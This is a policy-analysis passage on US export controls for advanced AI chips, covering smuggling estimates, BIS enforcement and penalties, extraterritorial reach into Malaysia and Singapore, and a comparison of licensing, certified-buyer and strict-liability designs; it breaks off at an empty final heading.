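Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000.

Prosecutors say the Earthmade owner bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, the $810 million worth of servers in the Earthmade and Super Micro cases would be about 2,900 units, or about 23,000 chips at the usual eight per server. The true number is probably lower because some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

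The two alleged schemes ran from 2023 to 2025. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips a year for only two of those years, the two cases would account for about 8 percent of the total. If they moved 10,000 a year, the cases would involve more chips than the total, so the bottom of the range looks too low. These comparisons depend on allegations that no jury has tested.

Other reports suggest that prosecutors have seen only part of the trade. In February 2026, House subcommittee chairman Bill Huizenga cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions $12 billion in reported deals between Nvidia and a company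 called Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If a tenth of them did, they would be worth more than the chips in the two criminal cases combined.

### What BIS can inspect

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. In these checks, officials verify who has the goods and how they are using them. Troutman (2025) counted more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries the year before. About 97 percent of the 2025 checks took place after shipment, when they can expose a smuggler but are too late to stop the first delivery.

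The Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how BIS picks high-risk shipments to check, records the results and follows up on violations. The inspector general made six recommendations, and BIS agreed with four. Inspectors who only count servers during a visit can also miss violations, as the Super Micro allegations suggest.

BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted servers worth almost six times that much. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration has asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives a lower enforcement figure, about $255 million of a total BIS request of $450 million. BIS also wants 40 more officers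 abroad. They would help most in Southeast Asia, where the Super Micro and Earthmade routes allegedly ran.

### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a supplier knows that a sale is forbidden and expects a profit of 20 percent. For a sale worth *V*, the profit is 0.2*V* and the maximum civil fine on a large sale is 2*V*. If *p* is the chance that BIS catches the supplier and imposes that fine, the expected gain is:

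0.2*V* − *p* × 2*V*

The gain falls to zero when *p* is 10 percent. Below that, a supplier that cares only about money will make the sale. In general, the break-even value of *p* is the profit on the sale divided by the fine.

| What the supplier pays if caught | Break-even chance at 20% profit | Break-even chance at 50% profit |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the value, at once | 10% | 25% |
| Twice the value, five years later | 16% | 40% |
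| Three times the value, at once | 7% | 17% |

The second row assumes the supplier can earn 10 percent a year on the money while it waits. Five years is a realistic delay, since Cadence's violations ended in 2020 and it settled in 2025. The third row adds forfeiture of the sale's proceeds after a conviction. The 50 percent column may be more accurate for smugglers, because banned goods usually sell at a premium.

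If the chance of prosecution is near the 8 percent suggested by the two criminal cases, fines alone are probably too weak to deter smuggling. They are even weaker against a front company, which can close with no money left to pay them.

Prison deters people whom a fine does not, because shareholders bear most of the cost of a company's fine, while the executive who approved the sale serves the prison sentence. But the prosecutor must prove willfulness and must have the defendant in custody, which is difficult when the defendant lives abroad.

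Losing the right to export can cost an established company much more than the fine. If the forbidden sale is 1 percent of its yearly exports, a three-year ban costs it 60*V* in lost profit at the same 20 percent margin. Together with the fine, that lowers the break-even chance to about 0.3 percent. But a front company has no other exports to lose, and Nvidia presumably knows that BIS might hesitate to ban a company so important.

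David Peters, the BIS official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement* reports that he compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 with up to $1.2 million under the law on military exports. The higher maximum would matter for small sales, but it would not have affected Applied Materials, because $1.2 million for each of its 54 alleged reexport violations is about $65 million, far less than it paid. Peters also asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. This would help with violations that take years to uncover, but it would also allow longer delays before punishment.

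### More punishment and less advice

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called the penalties before the Trump administration "anemic" and argued that too many companies had treated export controls as a cost of doing business. This is plausible, because a company that expects a small fine can add it to the price.

BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, almost entirely because of one case, in which Cadence paid $95 million. Criminal enforcement grew more broadly, with indictments and arrests up from 112 to 162.

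Meanwhile, companies are getting less help complying. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that BIS is processing license applications more slowly, partly because of staff turnover and the shutdown. Matthew Axelrod, who ran BIS enforcement under President Biden, said he would "much rather" help companies comply than penalize them. He told a panel, as reported by Kharon, that by the time of a penalty "the national security harm has already happened".

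Kessler and Axelrod are worried about different offenders. Someone who builds dummy servers already understands the rules and must be deterred by the threat of prison. A small data center operator who is unsure whether its customers count toward the computing threshold needs advice from BIS. That advice also gives BIS evidence of what a company knew, so cutting outreach to pay for investigations would weaken some of the cases that investigators bring.

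### Has anyone paid a penalty over hosted access or model weights?

BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty for providing hosted access to an AI model or for transferring model weights. The Commerce Department withdrew its order to Anthropic without penalizing the company, and the control on weights ended before anyone had to comply with it.

The closest case is a $2 million settlement in October 2026 with Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical design software. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), Lambda sent USB keys that unlocked its software to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, which was on the Entity List. BIS treated the keys as "access information" because they released the software to the customer. Lambda also kept offering updates to another customer after BIS had listed that customer.

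BIS might try to extend this reasoning to the access keys that AI providers issue, since these also unlock a product. The comparison is imperfect because Lambda's customers received software to run themselves, while a customer of a hosted model receives only answers. The point about updates applies more easily. A provider that supplies a customer every day has to keep checking who that customer is after the account opens.

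Lambda's buyers, like those of Cadence and Applied Materials, were unfit because they were on a list. In the smuggling cases, the problem was that the chips went to China. None of these suppliers faced punishment for selling to a buyer that had poor security or failed to screen its own customers.

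## How far do one country's rules reach abroad?

Applied Materials paid a penalty of about $252 million over machines that went to China from South Korea. BIS could penalize the company because US export rules depend on what an item is, even when it is outside the United States. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything inside the United States, every item of US origin "wherever located", and some products that foreign companies make abroad with American parts or technology. A Malaysian company with no American owners, staff or offices can therefore break US law by what it does with a server covered by these rules in its own building. American officials have no power to search that building, so they depend on the company or the Malaysian government to learn of a violation.

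### The legal hooks

The simplest basis for applying U.S. rules abroad is the re-export, which BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. A data center company in Johor, Malaysia, needs a U.S. license to sell a used H100 server to a buyer in Shanghai, even though no American takes part in the sale.

A transfer within a foreign country can also need a license. If the Johor data center sells the server to another company in Johor, the server has a new end user, and BIS calls that a "transfer (in-country)".

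The foreign direct product rule covers goods that may never have been in the United States. A product made abroad can come under US rules if it is the direct result of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it uses essential equipment that is itself the direct result of such technology. Testing machines count as essential, so a chip factory in Taiwan may be subject to US rules because one tester on its production line is the direct result of American technology.

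BIS has several versions of this rule, each covering particular products and particular destinations or buyers. In one case, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a BIS license to send these developers chips that the developers had designed.

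A foreign-made product normally falls outside US rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed countries. A Japanese company could therefore normally ship a $10 million data center module containing $2 million worth of American chips to Malaysia without coming under the rules. But section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on data centers that serve restricted-country companies, has no minimum US content, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that rule, the company would need a license if it knew the module was going to a data center over the computing threshold. The lack of a minimum probably makes little difference for ordinary AI servers, because the chips usually account for well over a quarter of the price.

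Deemed exports, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also restricted, take place inside the United States. A chip designer in California may need a license before she shows a Chinese colleague in her office the plans for a new processor. BIS's definition covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a finished program, so she could let him use the company's finished software. A deemed re-export takes place abroad, for example when a Malaysian engineer in Johor shows the plans to an Iranian one.

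### One server and three companies

Suppose a California company sells a server with eight H100 chips to a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor. The company must get a BIS license before shipping the server, because since November 2026 the agency has required one for such chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. If the data center had an American parent, the company could send BIS monthly reports instead.

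The data center first rents the server to a Malaysian bank. It already rents 94 identical servers to companies with Chinese parents, which puts it just under the threshold of 12,000,000 in section 744.24. When the bank's lease ends, the data center wants to rent the server to a Singaporean company whose parent is in Shenzhen. That would bring the total to 95 × 8 × 15,832, or 12,032,320, so the data center now needs a US license for the server even though it has not moved.

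WilmerHale notes that this duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. The Legal 500 interprets the rule as also imposing a continuing duty to monitor on the seller, who may have to give notice and seek authorization after learning of the new customer.

The Singaporean company has the weakest connection to US law because it only logs in. It ships and transfers nothing, so the license requirement doesn't seem to apply to it. If it knows that the data center has no license, BIS could try to use General Prohibition 10, which forbids going ahead with a transaction while knowing of a violation. BIS could also put the company on the Entity List without proving a violation.

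| Event | Whom does US law bind? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| The server leaves California for Johor | The seller | Export to a country that needs a license |
| The data center rents it to a Malaysian bank | Nobody needs a new license | The use is permitted |
| The data center rents it to the Chinese-owned company instead | The data center | Change of use, which counts as an in-country transfer |
| The data center sells it to a company in Bangkok | The data center | Re-export to a country that needs a license |
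| The Chinese-owned company trains a model on it | Perhaps the company, if it knows of a violation | General Prohibition 10 |

If the California company had sold the server to a data center in Texas instead, the Singaporean company could rent it without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, which doesn't cover chips inside the United States. A change of use there wouldn't count as an in-country transfer either, because according to National Law Review, such a transfer must happen within a "foreign country".

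A partial defense of this gap is that American investigators can subpoena a data center in Texas, and a court can order it to cut off a customer. But investigators have to know which customer to look for, and the United States never finished its rule requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The Malaysian operator might also reasonably object to having to refuse a customer that its American competitor can take.

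### Europe's narrower rule

The European Union also restricts exports according to what the exporter knows, but its rule applies mainly when goods leave the EU. Under Article 4 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, an exporter must notify its national authority if it is "aware" that an item not on the EU's control list is meant for certain purposes. The authority then decides whether the export needs a license. The purposes are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods.

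Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, a Dutch company selling ordinary cooling pumps to a foreign data center would have to notify the authorities if it learned that the site was running simulations for a missile program. Under BIS's end-use controls in the US, the exporter's knowledge triggers the license requirement without a decision by an official. BIS also defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, whereas Article 4 uses only the word "aware". EU member states may extend the rule to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

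Article 4 imposes no duty on the Dutch company if it learns about the missiles only after the pumps arrive, because the export is over. A Malaysian buyer that passes the pumps on generally needs no European license. This limits the EU's control considerably but avoids most disputes over jurisdiction. Article 4 lists only forbidden purposes, so it would not stop a sale to a buyer who is merely careless.

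### Evidence in another country

In February 2025, Singapore's authorities began investigating several companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. One was Megaspeed, which rents out computing power and has a Malaysian arm called Speedmatrix. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore also worked with the United States on an inspection at Megaspeed in June 2025.

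Seventeen months later, the governments had still received little evidence from each other. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The same week, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". His ministry then clarified that this did not mean it had cleared the company.

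Johari later said that he had still seen no documents showing that data center tenants had re-exported chips. He wanted to know who had done it and to see their shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, as quoted in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. This is a fair position for a minister, but it is also convenient for Malaysia because the country earns money from the data centers.

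Investigators who rely on sales records can end up looking in the wrong country. According to figures from 2025, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says that the vast majority of chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

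Renting chips leaves even less evidence for customs officers. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, which could help expose smuggling. A customer in China who uses a server in Johor over the internet needs no permit, because no chip leaves the country. Malaysia also doesn't require data centers to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

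BIS avoided some of these problems on November 24, 2026, by adding Megaspeed and six related entities to the Entity List. Malaysia then told its data center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Leasing floor space to a company is not an export, so Malaysia's instruction seems to go further than the American listing. BIS probably could not have enforced such a ban in Johor on its own. BIS's information may also have been imperfect, since Malaysia says only two of the three entities listed as Malaysian are Malaysian.

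### Why host governments have cooperated

Malaysia's public position is that anyone who buys American chips must accept American conditions. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," Johari said. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. He also wants the United States to check buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips.

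The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of ongoing construction.

Malaysia could lose far more by defying the United States. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. American investors were the largest foreign group, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with around 38 billion from China. BIS has also warned that countries that evade the November rule could face import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in its export control system. Malaysia's consent is real,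 but it consents partly because it has only one good supplier.

Singapore's promise is more limited. It doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it says it will help American officials carry out checks and will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade the controls. Lying about where a server is going can be an offense under Singapore's own law. It is less clear what the authorities would do about a data center that rented too many chips to Chinese companies without lying about it.

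### China's objections and the risk of conflicting orders

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese enterprises and "those of other countries", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to the same newspaper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Both ministries threatened countermeasures but named none. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper. NDTV Profit describes the Foreign Ministry's reaction in much the same way, citing the state news agency Xinhua.

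The United States can answer that nobody has to buy American chips and that a seller may attach conditions to a sale. This argument applies well to a server that leaves California next month. It is weaker for a server that has been in Johor since 2024, because its owner bought it before BIS announced the condition, and weaker still for a foreign-made chip that comes under US rules only because of the equipment in the factory.

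China could also make it illegal to obey such rules. Since January 2021, its Commerce Ministry has had the power to order Chinese citizens and companies not to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustifiably extraterritorial. If the ministry gave the parent company in Shenzhen such an order, the parent might have to refuse to tell the Johor data center who owned it. The data center would then be unable to answer the server maker's questions about its customers, and would have to drop the customer or risk its supply of chips. Complying with BIS regulations would not excuse the parent from the order, since the regulations do not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law.

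### What a refused buyer can use instead

A Chinese company that can't rent chips in Johor has other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that data centers abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year. About three-quarters of that, or 18 percent of the total, was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. A perfectly enforced rule on renting abroad would therefore remove at most about a quarter of China's capacity. That would still hurt, especially since the institute had expected the share to reach 31 percent by the end of 2027. Chinese companies could replace some of the lost capacity with chips made at home or rented in Texas.

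AI models are easier to replace. The National Law Review cites two evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In May 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly eight months behind the best models. In July, it judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it. Later in July, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Moonshot promised to publish that model's weights too.

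One leaderboard is weak evidence of overall ability, and developers in both countries have released newer models since July. If the gap is still around six months, refusing a foreign buyer the best American model delays its access to that level of ability by about half a year. The delay could be worthwhile if the model finds unknown flaws in banking software, because the banks could use the time to repair them. It would do much less against a buyer who wants an ordinary chatbot and can already download a good enough one. General tests also don't show how far the Chinese models trail in a specific dangerous skill, such as designing toxins.

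In the 1990s the United States used export controls to restrict strong encryption, but encryption programs still became freely available around the world. Solicitors Journal (2026) explains that the controls then put American companies at a disadvantage without much benefit to national security. It notes that AI differs from encryption because the best models mostly stay on their developers' machines, where the developers can cut off access, and because running one usually takes hardware on the scale of a data center. Neither difference would stop a foreign government with its own data center and a good open model.

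BIS can do little about Chinese model weights on a public website, because its rules don't cover technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. BIS has made a few exceptions. One covers computer files for making guns, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online if they are ready to load into a machine tool. BIS could perhaps write a similar exception for American model weights, but that would give foreign buyers even more reason to use Chinese ones.

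### What worries American allies

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, companies in countries allied with the United States were among the customers who lost access. President Macron of France raised the matter that month over lunch at the G7 summit, in front of President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

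Most of those customers had little protection in their contracts. Solicitors Journal, drawing on research at Queen Mary University of London, reports that standard AI contracts often excuse the supplier from providing the service after a government order, but usually still require the customer to pay.

The European Commission published its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act earlier in June, before the shutdown, though the shutdown probably helped the case for it. The proposal aims to "reduce critical external dependencies" by supporting AI research and more data centers in the EU, and by steering public bodies, and possibly private companies, toward cloud providers based there. Solicitors Journal doubts that the EU can create a thriving industry by law and subsidy this late.

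A European cloud would protect its customers from only some American decisions. If it ran a European model, the Commerce Department could not shut that model off by writing to an American company. But its chips would probably come from Nvidia, and US rules would still apply to them in Europe. Its choice of models would also be limited. The National Law Review describes the French company Mistral as the only developer outside the United States and China that observers consistently place near the frontier. Other national projects, such as Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think, use versions of Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba.

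The June order set no security requirement, so allies could do nothing to keep access. With a published safeguards condition, a foreign buyer or its government would at least know what it had to fix.

### Supplying countries that have safeguards

The US government once drafted a weak version of such a condition for whole countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, most countries would have had a default allocation of chips with a combined processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Faegre Drinker, a country could have as much as doubled its allocation by giving the United States satisfactory national security commitments. The US government alone would have decided whether those commitments were satisfactory.

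*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international body that would set standards for civilian AI, check whether each country's regulation met them, and certify countries rather than individual companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI had been used to make them, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Each certified country's regulators would still have to supervise its companies.

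Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes three commitments for the United States and its allies, which already control most of the supply of advanced chips. They would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use export controls, among other means, to stop countries outside the group from undercutting the first two commitments.

Under both proposals, a recipient is unfit if its country lacks safeguards, whatever safeguards the buyer itself has. This would help a careful company that is in a well-regulated country but now fails a headquarters test, though not a careful company in a badly regulated country. A careless start-up in a certified country would still get its model unless that country had a rule against supplying such buyers. The United States has no such rule, so if the standard included customer screening, an honest inspector might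 have to refuse the United States a certificate.

Whether a country would join depends on what it can get outside the group. If access to the group's chips is worth 100 to a country, and the required regulation and inspections reduce that benefit by 20, joining is worth 80.

| Value of what outsiders will supply | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | Join |
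| 50 | 80 | 50 | Join |
| 90 | 80 | 90 | Stay out |

Outside supply also gives members more reason to cheat. If outsiders offer 50, an expelled member loses only 30, because its payoff falls from 80 to 50. With a 20 percent chance of getting caught and expelled, the expected loss from secretly selling chips to an excluded country is 6, so any sale with a larger profit is worth the risk. If outsiders offered nothing, the expected loss would be 16.

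The calculation leaves out countries that want the regulation for its own sake, as many in Europe do, and countries that would refuse foreign inspectors whatever they were offered. It also treats the outside offer as fixed, although the group's refusals to sell make supplying from outside more attractive. A country that can buy the group's chips will pay little for worse ones, but a country that can't may pay nearly their full value.

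The outside offer for chips is probably still poor. Chinese companies were renting about a quarter of their country's computing capacity abroad in 2026, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers had few good chips to spare for anyone else. The outside offer for models is already close to the bottom row of the table, because a country can download a Chinese model about six months behind the best without accepting any inspections. A group that wanted countries to adopt safeguards would therefore do better to offer chips than access to models. It would also need to promise that certified countries would not suddenly lose their supply. After June 2026, an American promise of that kind would need more backing than a letter from the Commerce Secretary.

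## Would licenses, certificates or strict liability work better than a test of knowledge?

Suppose two small companies in Penang, Malaysia, send a seller in California order forms that look the same. Each wants a server with eight H100 chips to rent out by the hour. One company checks who its customers are and employs a good security engineer. The other rents to anyone with a credit card and never changed the factory password on its last server.

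A government that wants only the careful company to get its server could forbid sales to buyers the seller knows lack safeguards. It could also require a license for every sale to Malaysia, or allow sales only to certified buyers. Under strict liability, it would let the seller choose its buyers but make the seller pay for any harm that results.

| Design | Who pays to find out about the buyer? | Likely mistakes | Effect on the careful company |
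|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | The seller, if it looks | The careless company gets a server because nobody asked | Usually none |
| License for every sale | The seller applies and officials judge | Officials delay or refuse harmless sales | It waits for its server |
| Certified buyers only | The buyer and the certifier | A certificate goes out of date, or a good buyer has none | It pays for a certificate before its first order |
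| Strict liability | The seller or its insurer | A rich seller refuses too many buyers and a poor one too few | It pays more, or can't buy |

### A license for every sale

Since November 2026, both Penang companies have needed a license, however they plan to use the server. BIS requires one for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other senior officials.

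A license requirement removes the seller's reason to stay ignorant, because the seller must apply even if it knows nothing bad about the buyer. But officials may not ask about the buyer's safeguards either. They decide case by case and, according to National Law Review, consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the export controls in the buyer's country work, and how closely that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, so a company in Malaysia could have good safeguards and still be held back by the country's export controls.

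If the careless company had a parent company in Ohio, it could get its server without a license. The seller would only have to send BIS a report by the first business day of the next month, listing the parties and their parents, the product, the quantity, the computing power and the date. BIS would learn where the server went but not who could rent it. The exclusion does nothing about carelessness, though it makes some sense against smuggling because a US court can reach an American parent's staff and assets.

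Officials also have to process the applications. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned that the government lacked the staff for thousands of licensing decisions, noting that the Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42. A large company can survive such a wait more easily than one whose whole business is a single server. Shares in two Malaysian data center builders fell nearly 20 percent the day after BIS announced the rule, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, though investors were also reacting to the new limits on renting to Chinese companies.

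Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates already required a license before the November rule, though Holland & Knight lists the UAE among the destinations with a new requirement. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more favored group of countries but kept the license requirement for advanced chips, except for approved buyers, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the November rule carries this over. It adds that officials review UAE applications under a presumption of approval, so an unlisted company in Dubai may find it easier to get a license than a similar one in Singapore.

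### Tiers, limits and approved data centers

The Biden administration had tried to avoid judging every sale. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the license requirement for advanced chips to most of the world, then exempted many sales because of the buyer's country, the size of the order or the buyer's approved status. (It also restricted model weights.)

Buyers from the United States and 18 partners could receive chips in any of those countries without a license. They had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to a forbidden user, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Buyers in arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused a license. In the large middle group, which included Malaysia, a company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that officials would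 normally approve licenses for larger orders until the country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them.

A data center company could exceed these limits by becoming a "validated end user", which required it to meet strict security standards and report to BIS. Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could get "universal" status, a single authorization to build in most of the world. Companies from any country not under an arms embargo could apply for "national" status, which covered specified locations.

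A company with universal status could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in the middle group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An approved American company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the default allocation for the whole country, which was about 50,000 over three years. The Carnegie Endowment thought the 7 percent limit added little to security, given the other conditions.

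**Why officials wanted it.** Officials argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons and support cyberattacks, but could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". They also had to deal with China getting chips and computing power through other countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel described Chinese companies renting chips from American clouds and a rush of building in Malaysia. He estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of capacity, a figure that probably included unfinished sites.

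There was also a good reason for the rule to cover so many countries at once. After Washington restricted chips to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that new controls in Southeast Asia would move smuggling again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. That was a broad guess, but BIS did add Brazil to its list 18 months later.

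The Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, arguing that it would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Kharon notes that Nvidia had made a similar case against the rule.

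The diplomatic complaint was stronger. The middle group included Israel, India and Poland, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared the system to wartime rationing. CNAS (2025), the think tank that published the smuggling estimates, endorsed the rule's aims but still reported that its complexity had caused "substantial concern among international partners". It urged officials to match any revised rule to what they could enforce.

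The small-order exemption was also easy to abuse. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have bought 51,000 in a year, slightly more than a country's whole allocation. The Carnegie Endowment proposed cutting the exemption to about 300 chips.

The Diffusion Rule, however, would have been less of a burden for the companies in Penang. Either company could have bought its eight chips without a license or a security check. The November 2026 rule removed the small-order exemption, so a company that wants one server now needs official permission.

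### Selling only to certified buyers

The UAE list is the closest thing to a certified-buyer system now in force for AI chips. A seller needs no license if the recipient and every end user are on it. The first version covers the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and two Emirati ones, G42 and its affiliate Core42. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

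Certification simplifies the seller's task and moves the cost of checking the buyer's safeguards to the buyer and the government. That cost is much harder on small buyers. If an application with a security audit cost $100,000, it would add about 36 percent to the price of one $281,000 server, but less than 0.04 percent to an order for a thousand of them.

A certificate's value also depends on its criteria. BIS considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" along with American national security and foreign policy interests, but it publishes no minimum security standard. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, and to keep them the companies must become American by then or apply again. Becoming American would not in itself improve their security.

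BIS sensibly kept its end-use and end-user controls in force for those on the list, so a seller that learns of a forbidden use must still stop. The certificate replaces the routine license but not the knowledge test.

Some suppliers want the certainty of set procedures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its January 2025 rule for chip factories and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), as a response to public requests for more checking procedures. Under the November 2026 rule, these companies need a license to ship certain advanced chips for a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. A good buyer can lose its supply simply because the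 certifier hasn't reviewed it yet.

### Making the seller pay for the harm

Under strict liability, the government doesn't have to define adequate safeguards. The seller decides how carefully to check buyers because it pays damages when it misjudges one.

Suppose the seller earns 10 on each sale, a check costs 1, and one buyer in ten is careless. A careless buyer has a 1 percent chance of letting somebody do 5,000 worth of damage, and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance, so the expected damage is 50 for a careless buyer and 5 for a careful one. A seller that checks nobody expects to pay 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 in damages per applicant, leaving a profit of 0.5. A seller that checks every applicant and refuses the careless ones expects a profit of 0.9 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 3.5 per applicant.

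A seller that is strictly liable for harm will check its buyers' safeguards without an inspector telling it to, whereas a test of actual knowledge lets a supplier profit from ignorance. But the effect of strict liability depends on whether the seller can pay damages.

| Most the seller can pay | Profit per applicant without checks | Profit per applicant with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
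| 1,000 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

A seller with only 1,000 to lose does better by not checking, because the victims bear the rest of the damage. The second row also applies to a rich seller whose victims win only one case in five. Winning could be hard, since a victim would have to trace an attack to a model, the model to a rented server in Penang, and the server to California. A legislature could require sellers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to ask about buyers' safeguards. Insurance would help where sellers are too poor to pay damages, but it wouldn't help victims who lack evidence.

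Strict liability can also drive away useful trade. If a careful buyer's chance of causing damage were 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, the expected cost of 10 would wipe out a solvent seller's profit. The seller would have to raise its price or refuse everyone, and small foreign buyers with no record would probably be among the first it refused. In India, a 2010 law let nuclear plant operators recover damages from suppliers of defective equipment, and foreign reactor makers cited it for years as a reason not to build there.

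### When is a supplier the right party to check?

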